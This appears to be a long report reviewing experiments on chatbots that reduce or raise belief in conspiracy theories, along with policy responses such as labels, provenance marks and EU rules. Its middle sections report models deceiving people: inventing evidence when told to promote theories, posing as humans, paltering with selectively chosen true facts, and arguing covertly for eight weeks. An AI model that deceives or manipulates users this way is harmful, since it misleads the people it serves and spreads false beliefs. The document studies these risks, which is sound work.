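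The second experiment, which had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2, added a control group that talked to the model about something unrelated to their theory, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Belief fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9, in the debunking conversations and by 1.4 points in the control group. After debunking, 23 percent of those who began above 50 ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. This is a large change for one conversation, but more than three quarters of the believers in the debunking conversations still did not think their theory was probably false.

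A third group read a single message that the AI had tailored to their belief, and could not reply. The message had an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 percent). This is encouraging for threads on X, where Grok often replies to a user only once. But the message in the experiment responded to a participant's own explanation of why they believed the theory, whereas Grok usually has only a post and a short question to respond to.

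The importance of evidence also helps explain why a suspicious person might listen to a chatbot. The reader in the earlier example, who thought a chatbot's makers suppressed the truth, barely changed her mind when it denied a rumor, but she saw only a verdict. An argument can include facts that she can check elsewhere or recognize as relevant. For example, if the chatbot mentions the rod that held out the flag on the Moon, she can see without trusting the chatbot that a rod would make a flag stand out without wind.

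### Whether the messenger matters

The dialogues reduced belief even among people who trusted AI less than most participants, though the effect was smaller. Before the conversation, participants in the second experiment and in both 2024 experiments rated their agreement with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. Costello and colleagues combined the data from all three experiments, covering 2,594 people. Each additional point of trust was associated with a further 2.1-point reduction in belief. For people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the dialogues still reduced belief by 10.7 points.

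About four fifths of the people in this analysis came from the 2024 experiments, so the results depend heavily on data that later needed correcting. However, the influence of trust did not differ detectably between the three experiments. The trust question also covered only AI, so the analysis doesn't show how people who distrust official bodies would respond.

Another study, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the messenger matters. Some of the 955 participants were told that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but all of them talked to GPT-4o for two rounds. The label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5.

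In the "expert" group, 45 percent later wrote about their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. But more than 40 percent of each group dropped out, with slightly more dropouts in the "expert" group. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and again found no effect of the label.

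*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found the opposite. The final sample was 554 people in the US and Britain who had negative attitudes toward Covid-19 vaccines. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their belief fell by 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 points when they were told they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. In the control group, belief rose by almost 1 point. To support the deception, the model added occasional spelling mistakes and delays.

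The vaccine skeptics in this experiment also considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human, even though many people think machines are impartial. A statistical analysis linked this perception to the AI's weaker effect. These participants resemble a low-trust community more than those in most of the other experiments do, although people who want to avoid one vaccine don't necessarily distrust the news media or the courts.

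The study may exaggerate the advantage of the human label. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been easier to convince in general. The researchers found no difference between the two groups in age, education or initial belief, but they did not measure gullibility. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because health is a more personal subject, or because people had grown warier of chatbots by the time of the second study. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In both studies, though, the arguments worked when people knew that they came from an AI.

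Political distrust can also reduce the effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found this by warning some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among participants who had strongly held an economic misconception, 34 percent of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the strongest warning. In a low-trust community, people may hear such warnings every day from fellow members they like more than a researcher.

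### Antisemitic theories

Some conspiracy theories are part of a prejudice that people may have held for much of their lives. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether arguments could still weaken belief in such theories. Their January 2025 study included 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. One group talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against their belief. For comparison, a second group discussed working from home with the AI, and a third read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

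The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the conversation about working from home and 9.3 points more than the bare warning. The warning alone therefore reduced belief by only about 4 points more than the conversation about working from home. If participants had lowered their ratings just to please the researchers, the warning should have worked better, because it made clear which answer the researchers preferred.

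The study also shows why tailored arguments may have an advantage. Among participants who believed that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60 percent of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so a leaflet rebutting the most common claims would have missed most of what these participants said.

The dialogue worked less well for the quarter of participants who most strongly believed the six antisemitic theories overall, and for those who viewed Jews least favorably. It did not change the average participant's opinion of Jews, but among the 266 who began with an unfavorable opinion, it raised ratings of Jews by 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group.

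About three quarters of the participants returned a month later. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82 to 67 during the experiment and had since risen only to 70. But belief in the control group had declined over the same month, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the original effect remained, which makes it less durable than the 2024 study suggested. The debunking group's scores alone would have made the effect look more durable than it was.

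### Theories about events still in the news

An AI can draw on decades of rebuttals when arguing about the Moon landing, but it has far less material a week after a shooting. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments after two attacks. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the attack. The second took place six to eight days after the murder of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the murder.

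In two experiments, one after the Trump shooting and one after Kirk's murder, participants talked to a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds about the attack or about cats and dogs, or they read a list of 15 facts about the attack with links to news reports. Conversations about the attack reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points in both experiments compared with conversations about pets, roughly half the effect on older theories in *Just the Facts*. They also reduced belief more than the fact list did, by 5.6 points in the first experiment and 6.5 in the second.

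Little was known about the man who shot Trump, so the AI used fewer facts than it had against older theories. It more often told people to wait for evidence, asked what would change their minds, and pointed out that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot. For example, it told one person to distinguish incomplete transparency from a deliberate cover-up. Conspiratorial belief still fell, but trust in the official explanation did not rise, perhaps because there hardly was one yet. After Kirk's murder, when the authorities had named a suspect and released some of his messages, trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points.

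This use of caution seems to conflict with the finding that factual arguments are essential. A likely explanation is that pointing out weak evidence for a theory also counts as reasoning, and the AI could not do this in the version without evidence. People may also hold a theory less firmly when it is only a week old.

The evidence is mixed on whether the dialogues made people more skeptical of later theories. Two months after the first attack, another gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. People who had talked to the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would be hidden from most people. But in the Kirk study, the dialogues had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later.

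In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Perplexity and Grok had made the same mistake on X the day after the shooting. Only seven of the 34 conversations were with the conspiracy believers the study focused on, and excluding them made no real difference to the immediate effects. Outside an experiment, though, one of those seven believers could have posted a screenshot as proof that the AI was hiding a murder.

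Neither experiment covered the first hours after an attack. Police had already arrested Tyler Robinson when the Kirk study began, and the false accusation against Michael Mallinson had long since spread. We don't know whether an AI would have helped on the first day, when the researchers could have listed few facts and many chatbots were repeating rumors.

These experiments all treat a fall in belief as a success, which is reasonable only if the theory is false. Officials sometimes hide things, and an AI instructed to argue against every suspicion would argue against a correct one. An AI can also use the same kind of conversation to strengthen belief in a false theory.

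### Questions instead of arguments

A chatbot can avoid factual errors by making no factual claims. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) took this approach in a survey of 2,036 Americans. Street epistemology means talking with people about how they came to believe something, without trying to prove them wrong. The chatbot asked participants for their reasons for agreeing with a conspiracy theory, and then for any doubts. Two other groups wrote down either their reasons or their doubts without talking to a chatbot.

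Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the chatbot had no measurable effect beyond that of writing in a text box. Belief also fell by about as much when people reflected on their doubts about ordinary statements, such as the claim that spicy food is good for the metabolism, so questions alone may weaken true beliefs as easily as false ones.

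The drops in belief are hard to interpret because every participant did some kind of reflection. Regression to the mean could explain part of them, since the researchers chose statements that participants had rated fairly highly. *Just the Facts* indirectly checks the effect of reflection. In the standard version, people explained their evidence before first rating their belief, and they started at 80.5. People who rated first started at 82.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explaining one's reasons therefore seems to change belief very little, at least before anyone replies with counterevidence.

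The questioning study also divided people by their general tendency to see plots, measured with statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places." In the most conspiracy-minded third, none of the exercises had a significant effect, and some estimates pointed toward slightly stronger belief. Arguments may work better than questions with this group, but the results for arguments are mostly about certainty in a single theory. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among people who were almost certain of their chosen theory, but a person can be sure that the CIA killed Kennedy and still trust the authorities about vaccines. Someone who sees plots everywhere may give up one theory and keep the rest of the worldview. The weaker effect among people who believed several antisemitic theories is consistent with this.

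### Believers among friends

Members of a low-trust community hear their beliefs repeated by people they trust. *Just the Facts* includes one measure of this in its second experiment, where participants used a slider from "none of them" to "all of them" to show how many people close to them had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter with the highest answers (229 people), the dialogue reduced belief by 7.3 points compared with the control conversation.

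The average effect across the whole experiment was about 13 points, so 7.3 points may mean that a supportive circle cuts the effect nearly in half. The difference may also be chance, because the full analysis showed no clear relationship between social support and the effect, and a few hundred people are too few to settle the question. The dialogues reduced belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world and by 14.7 among the rest, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Both patterns are in the direction one would expect if committed group members are harder to persuade, but they also suggest that arguments would still have some effect on them.

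A distrustful community provides more than agreement among friends, though. On The Great Awakening, members praised the chatbot that supported their theory and dismissed the one that did not. Someone who changed their mind there might lose friends or standing. Participants in the experiments lost nothing by lowering their belief ratings, and nobody they knew was watching. They returned to their ordinary lives afterward, so the effects that remained after one or two months must have lasted through some contact with friends and social media, but the studies did not record what those friends said.

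How researchers find participants also matters. *Just the Facts* recruited through CloudResearch, a service that supplies volunteers for online studies. Its first experiment excluded 1,828 of the 3,988 people who began it because they did not describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who took part in the two experiments were general survey takers rather than members of a movement, and they were better educated and less religious than Americans overall. They did not know in advance that the studies were about conspiracy theories, which makes it less likely that only open-minded believers signed up. But the studies could not include anyone who refuses to take university surveys. Ballot and colleagues were more restrictive, recruiting only people who had already used a chatbot.

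A conversation can only help people who agree to have it. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the dialogue moved about 22 percent more believers below the midpoint than the control conversation did. If 5 percent of a community's believers agreed to such a conversation and responded equally well, it would move about one believer in a hundred (0.05 × 0.22 ≈ 0.01). The 5 percent is hypothetical because no one has measured how many members of a low-trust community would agree to argue with an AI. Those who agreed might also be people who already had doubts.

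Rabb and colleagues warn that believers could come to see a debunking chatbot as part of the conspiracy, and that it could reinforce the theories it argues against. They suggest telling people openly what the chatbot is for. The version of the dialogue that announced the AI's aim still reduced belief by 9 points, so openness does not necessarily eliminate the effect. But its participants had already agreed to take part in a study, while a member of a distrustful group who reads the same announcement can close the page.

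## Conversations that argue for conspiracy theories, and what people post afterwards

An AI can also talk people into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a theory, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue either against it, as in the debunking studies, or for it. The researchers call arguing for the theory "bunking," and a conversation in which the AI does this is a promoting dialogue.

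Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it on the same 0-to-100 scale as in the debunking studies. Only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75 could continue, because they had room to move in either direction. This allowed arguments for and against the theories to be tested on the same kind of people. If the arguments for had been tested on skeptics and the arguments against on believers, differences between the groups could have affected the comparison. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes.

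### Belief rises as easily as it falls

Three of the experiments used GPT-4o under different conditions. The table gives the average change in belief, rounded to whole points.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | After a promoting dialogue | After a debunking dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +14 | −12 |
| Standard | 814 | +12 | −13 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +5 | −11 |

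With the safeguards removed, the AI raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, and the small difference could be due to chance. The standard model produced almost the same results. It also argued for the theories just as readily, so any safeguards OpenAI had given it did not block such requests.

The averages don't show how many people changed their views sharply. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of participants shifted by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 8 percent after promotion. Promotion mostly persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led more of them to give one up. But promotion sometimes had a stronger effect. One participant rated the claim that the government sprays chemtrails to control behavior at 49 before the conversation and 99 afterward. The AI had cited supposedly classified documents and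 laboratory findings of metals in the air, and the participant's last message said that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change."

*Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, found that debunking works mainly through factual claims, and the researchers think promoting conspiracy theories works the same way. People can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, so an invented laboratory finding may persuade them as much as a real one.

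People did not necessarily think less of an AI that misled them. In the experiment without safeguards, participants thought the AI promoting conspiracy theories made stronger arguments and gave them more new information than the one debunking them. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after promotion. But the evidence is inconsistent. When Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking AI a little higher. The paper's discussion still describes the promoting AI as better liked.

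### What a truth constraint changes

In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate claims. Conversations that argued for a conspiracy theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while those that argued against one still lowered it by 11.0.

In about 15 percent of the promoting conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory at all. It often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85 percent, the AI did what it was told, but less effectively than before. Working backward from the average, those conversations must have raised belief by about 7.9 points:

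0.85 × 7.9 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.6

The researchers credit the improvement largely to the conversations in which the AI changed sides, but by this calculation, weaker arguments contributed slightly more. Weaker arguments reduced the rise from about 12 points to 8, and the changes of side reduced it from 8 to about 5.

The comparison is between experiments run at different times, so participants weren't randomly assigned to have the constraint or not. Those in the constrained experiment were also about 11 years younger on average. Still, debunking worked about equally well in all three experiments, so a difference between the samples probably doesn't explain why promotion became so much weaker.

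### How true facts can mislead

Belief still rose under the truth constraint, and lies may have contributed less than expected to the rise in the other two GPT-4o experiments. The AI was free to invent evidence in those two, but most of its claims in the promoting conversations were accurate. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points with the safeguards removed and by 11.5 with the standard model, not far below the averages for all conversations.

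Researchers call the use of true statements to mislead "paltering." An advocate can pick out suggestive facts, omit context, or put unrelated facts side by side. In the invented water rumor, an AI could write that the company changed its disinfectant in March, that the hospital treated more people for stomach complaints that month, and that nobody notified customers. All three statements could be true. But if the company makes the same change every March, and a seasonal virus sends more people to the hospital at the same time each year, none of them is evidence that the water made people sick.

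Bayes' rule shows how far selection alone can move a reasonable person. Suppose there are ten independent clues about a rumor. Five of them each double the odds that it is true and five each halve the odds, so they cancel out. A reader who starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should stay there after hearing all ten. If she hears only the five supporting clues, all of them true, her odds double five times to 32 to 9, a probability of 78 percent.

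A fact-checker who checked each claim in such a conversation would find no errors. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Paltering fits neither category neatly, because it deceives people by leaving things out while giving them reasons that hold up when checked. A group can also mislead itself this way without anyone trying to persuade it, as voters in Arizona did when they fitted accurate reports about Sharpie pens into a story about a rigged election.

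### Correction under ideal conditions

After the promoting dialogue, the researchers told every participant that the AI might have used false information. Participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. This correction lowered belief by 17.7 points in the experiment without safeguards and by 14.6 points in the one with the standard model. In both experiments, belief ended lower than it had been before the promoting dialogue.

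Few people outside an experiment get a correction like this. Participants received it within minutes, from a source that had access to the full original conversation, and after an admission that the AI had probably misled them. Someone who reads a chatbot's argument in a Telegram channel may never see a rebuttal, or may see one only from an institution they distrust.

Because everyone got an immediate correction, the experiments can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted. Research on ordinary political opinions suggests that such effects can fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI shifted people's views on policy by 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when researchers contacted them again in September 2026. Some debunking effects have faded less, so how long a change lasts may depend on the subject.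 Belief in a theory could also last longer in a group whose members keep repeating it.

### What people would post

People can believe a theory without wanting to say so in public. In the fourth experiment, researchers therefore asked 1,272 participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The researchers used mock posts to avoid adding conspiracy theories to real platforms. Each participant talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5.2 with the developer's normal safeguards, although the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

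Five language models rated the stance of each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers took the median. They combined it with the author's willingness to share:

sharing score = (stance − 50) × likelihood of sharing

Belief and public expression can move in opposite directions. A post with a stance of 80 and a 50 percent likelihood of sharing scores 15. If its author becomes more convinced and writes a new post with a stance of 90, but is only 30 percent likely to share it, the score falls to 12.

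Costello and colleagues also used a simpler measure, which counts people as willing to share a post supporting the theory if they put their likelihood of sharing it above 50 percent. After debunking dialogues, the proportion willing to share such a post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share a post against the theory rose by 22.2 points. The table shows the results when the researchers told the AI to promote the theory.

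| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it did | False claims among those supporting its assigned side | Change in belief (points) | Change in people willing to share a pro-conspiracy post (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

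Claude, Grok and Gemini all raised belief substantially. Willingness to share rose by an average of about 7 points across the three, less than a third of the drop after debunking. None of the three increases in willingness was statistically significant, although Claude's and Grok's came close.

The paper also reports that debunking changed posting 28 times as much as promotion did across all conversations. The ratio is so large because promotion's overall effect was close to zero, since the drop with GPT-5.2 almost exactly cancels the increases with the other three models. Among conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, debunking had roughly three times the effect of promotion, which is a fairer summary.

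Changes in belief only partly explain what people were willing to post. The correlation between the two was 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking, so belief accounted for about 17 and 12 percent of the variation in willingness to share (the squares of the correlations). Debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when their belief in it had not fallen. The researchers suggest that people hesitate to post something that may be false because it could damage their reputation. Someone who has just heard the counterarguments can also imagine a stranger raising them in a reply.

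However, the experiment had no control group that wrote two posts without hearing an argument in between. If reconsidering a post makes people 8 points less willing to share a pro-conspiracy one, whatever they have heard, then promotion by Claude, Grok and Gemini really added 15 points and debunking removed 16, so the two effects would be nearly equal. A similar shift would also have to explain the increase in posts against the theories, which seems less likely. Still, without a control group, we can be confident that the two kinds of conversation led to different posts, but less confident that debunking had the larger effect.

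### Which models refuse

When told to promote a theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and openly refused in 15.6 percent. It behaved much like GPT-4o under the truth constraint, even though nobody had told it to be accurate.

Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief the most while making far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini, which would fit the idea that much of the persuasion can come from selected facts. Claude may also just be more persuasive in general. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models on ordinary political issues and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

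A model that refuses one kind of harmful persuasion may comply with another. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as those involved in radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories in nearly every conversation, so its safeguards apparently did not apply as strictly to them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 had responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in a test about elections, half of which were harmful requests such as writing misinformation, but the test did not cover theories about chemtrails or the Moon landing.

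Newer models often complied when tested on related tasks. For *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models for misleading rhetoric, such as attacking a person instead of answering their claim. GPT-5.5 refused 53 percent of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47 percent, while Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused less than 1 percent. The wording of the request affected refusals much more than whether the claim was true. The models refused 27 percent of requests to deflect from true claims and 26 percent of those about false ones. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked models to write posts backing 540 false claims in a simulated social network. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Models may be more willing to write a post for a simulation than to deceive a person, so these numbers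 do not show how the same models would behave if asked to argue for a conspiracy theory in a conversation.

Good behavior can also disappear between versions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked models to score the reliability of a pseudoscientific statement. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 attempts in one round and 3 of 20 in another, but its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused. Claude Opus 4.1 refused every time on its website but never through the developers' interface. None of these tests repeats the fourth experiment with current models, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's successors share its resistance to promoting conspiracy theories.

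### Posts without an audience

The gap between belief and posting is the most hopeful result about rumors, but it may not hold in low-trust communities. The participants' posts had no readers to praise or mock them. Costello and colleagues cite research showing that what people say they would share is a useful guide to what they do share. It is probably a better guide when people post to a mixed audience of friends and strangers than to a group with strong expectations.

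If people hold back because sharing a dubious claim could hurt their reputation, the effect should depend on who sees the post. On a message board such as The Great Awakening, someone might gain standing by posting an answer that supports the theory and lose it by posting a rebuttal. Debunking could then change what a member privately thinks without changing what they post. No experiment has tested this, and one would need an audience of fellow believers, or at least a convincing imitation of one.

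Undecided people are also only part of such a community. Many members would presumably have given ratings above 75, so the researchers would have excluded them. We can therefore learn more from the experiments about newcomers who are unsure about a rumor than about regulars. Newcomers' opinions still matter, because a community can grow only by convincing people who were unsure.

Distrust of AI might offer some protection. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views made no reliable difference. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings about bias also weakened ChatGPT's corrections. A distrustful person might therefore resist a chatbot that argues for a conspiracy theory as well as one that argues against it, unless they have found a chatbot they consider to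 be on their side.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged the conversations and chose their topics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups, who used a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

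Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. Since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk persuasive AI poses to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. The lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because hardly anyone has measured how chatbots affect opinion in particular communities.

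The small effect could mean that covert arguments are weak or that people rarely encountered them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use an older distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. The average effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive an argument multiplied by its effect on them. If an argument moves opinion by 21 points among people who hear it, but only one in 20 hears it, the average change is about 1 point (0.05 × 21 ≈ 1).

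The share of people who receive a chatbot's argument for a conspiracy theory may vary enormously between groups. Most people have little reason to discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot, and most probably don't bring up chemtrails either. But a person absorbed in a theory might raise it every day, and someone who opens Uncensored AI or picks a conspiracist persona has asked for the argument. The field experiment is therefore good evidence that a slanted chatbot would have little effect on the general public's view of a subject that seldom comes up, but much weaker evidence about people who go to a chatbot to talk about a conspiracy theory.

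## What can reduce the harm

Different people control each step between a chatbot's answer and a rumor. A chatbot company can change its chatbot's answers, but not the caption someone adds to a screenshot. X can attach a note to a post, but the note is lost when someone copies the post to Telegram. A measure can therefore work well where it is applied and still never reach a low-trust community.

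### Answers for the first hours

Soon after a shooting, an assistant can name a suspect, refuse to answer, or explain that the police have not named anyone. Suppose that a correct answer does an amount of good b, a wrong one does an amount of harm c, and the answer is correct with probability p. Answering does more good than harm on average only if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which means:

p > c / (b + c)

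If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If naming an innocent man as a killer does ten times as much harm as naming the right man does good, the assistant should be more than 10/11 (about 91 percent) sure before it names anyone. While the police were still looking for Charlie Kirk's killer, no assistant had grounds for that much confidence in any name.

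Refusing to answer avoids the error but leaves the question to less careful sources, and some people take it as a sign of censorship. A dated statement of what is known avoids both problems. An assistant could have written, "As of the morning of September 11, police have released both men they detained and have named no suspect." That would have been useful at the time, and anyone who saw a screenshot a week later would have known it was old.

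Grok rarely declines to judge a claim. Among the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren recovered an answer, it declined in 2.1 percent and gave a mixed verdict in 20.0 percent. Making it more cautious would have a drawback, because many people who got a mixed verdict had probably asked about something true. When the researchers had Perplexity check a sample of the mixed verdicts, it reached a conclusion on 167 claims and rated 100 of them accurate.

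Misinformation researcher Cameron Martel suggested to Glauser that AI systems could refer breaking news and other hard claims to human fact-checkers. Fact-checkers could never handle every question users send to Grok, but many of the questions are about the same few claims. Grok replied 312 times about the fake airport video, and a single human check could have covered all those replies. Wack and Warren note that X now restricts Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, a cruder measure that reduces right answers as well as wrong ones.

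The wording of an answer also affects which parts remain when people pass it on. In the retelling experiment with Gemini, half of the hedges disappeared after one retelling. An assistant could make a caveat harder to lose by putting it in the same sentence as the claim. For example, "I found nothing about your town's water, only that utilities sometimes switch disinfectants" is harder to crop misleadingly than the same information spread over four sentences. A source named in that sentence would also stay in the screenshot, unlike a link below the answer.

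Companies can also limit personas, for example by showing the character's name beside every answer or by letting the persona change the tone but not the facts. The second rule may be hard to follow, because Grok's Fun Mode kept suspicions alive with jokes that contained no checkable claim. Requiring truthful claims weakened arguments for conspiracy theories but did not make them harmless. Publishing an assistant's full instructions would let outsiders check for slant, provided the company leaves nothing out, as xAI apparently did in 2025.

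None of these measures would affect a deliberately unrestricted service such as Uncensored AI, and some users might even switch to it if the large companies adopted stricter rules. Those rules would still protect the many people who ask a mainstream assistant an ordinary question and don't want to be misled.

### What a cropped screenshot leaves behind

Many assistants let users create a public link to a conversation, which shows readers the question and the whole answer. The link in Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt showed that somebody had asked Grok for dirt on him. Distrustful readers can use such a link to inspect the exchange themselves without relying on a fact-checker.

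However, the person who posts an answer decides whether to include the link. A link shows only one conversation, not the nineteen dull ones that the group threw away, and it may not reveal what the assistant remembered about the user. The link also creates another public page that a search tool can find, which is how Grok's answers got into Grokipedia. Seeing the prompt does not always help. Members of The Great Awakening could read the question that produced ChatGPT's theory about Michael Flynn, and those quoted were impressed anyway.

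Another option is provenance marks, which let software recognize AI-generated content. They can be placed in a file's metadata (information stored alongside the content) or in the content itself, as a watermark. A screenshot creates a new image, so it loses the metadata attached to the original text. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. It could in principle survive a screenshot, but a detector needs enough words to find it, and a cropped image may contain only two sentences. The law firm PLMJ notes that the European Union's code of practice on marking treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and restricts it to specialists.

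Even a perfect mark would show only that a text came from a chatbot, which hardly anyone is asking. A person who writes "Even the AI admits it" has already said so. Readers are missing the prompt, the date, the persona the chatbot was given and the rest of the answer. The lack of a mark would not expose an invented screenshot either, because genuine screenshots usually lack one too.

Visible AI labels have a similar weakness. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) describes a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Labeling a news article about a proposed policy as AI-generated made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for the policy or make people more worried about online misinformation in general. Readers of a news article may see AI as a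 shortcut the journalist took, but in a group that regards a chatbot as an impartial or reluctant witness, the same label could make a claim more convincing.

Labels that warn about accuracy have more evidence behind them. Glauser describes an experiment by Martel in which more than 14,000 Americans judged true and false headlines. Warnings from fact-checkers reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28 percent and sharing of them by roughly 25 percent. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16 percent, which suggests that a warning can discourage people from sharing a false headline even if they distrust its source.

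Getting such warnings onto posts is difficult because someone must first check the claim, and the platform must agree to show the result. Meta has ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, and a platform that attracts people by promising not to moderate them has little reason to start one.

### What EU law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Companies with systems already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the law but do not bind the courts. The last column applies the guidelines to a posted chatbot answer.

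| Duty | Who must comply | Effect on a posted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | The company that provides the chatbot | Protects the person who asked, but not those who later see a copy |
| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | The company that provides the chatbot | Covers the original text answer, but the mark may not survive a screenshot |
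| Label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | People and organizations that use AI professionally | Does not apply to private individuals |

Article 50's labeling duty covers only professional use, so a retired teacher who posts a chatbot's answer in a Telegram channel does not have to label it. An influencer might have to, because the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. But text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it, including checking the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A summary visible only to the person who requested it does not count as published, and neither does a text in a small private group. X and other platforms do not have this duty when they only pass on users' posts, although the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks.

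The marking rule also has gaps that matter for retelling. A chatbot's summary of an article needs a mark, but a chatbot's translation of the article does not, although translation can also distort a message. A more basic limit is that these duties concern where a text came from, not whether it is true, so a company that correctly marks a fabricated answer has met them.

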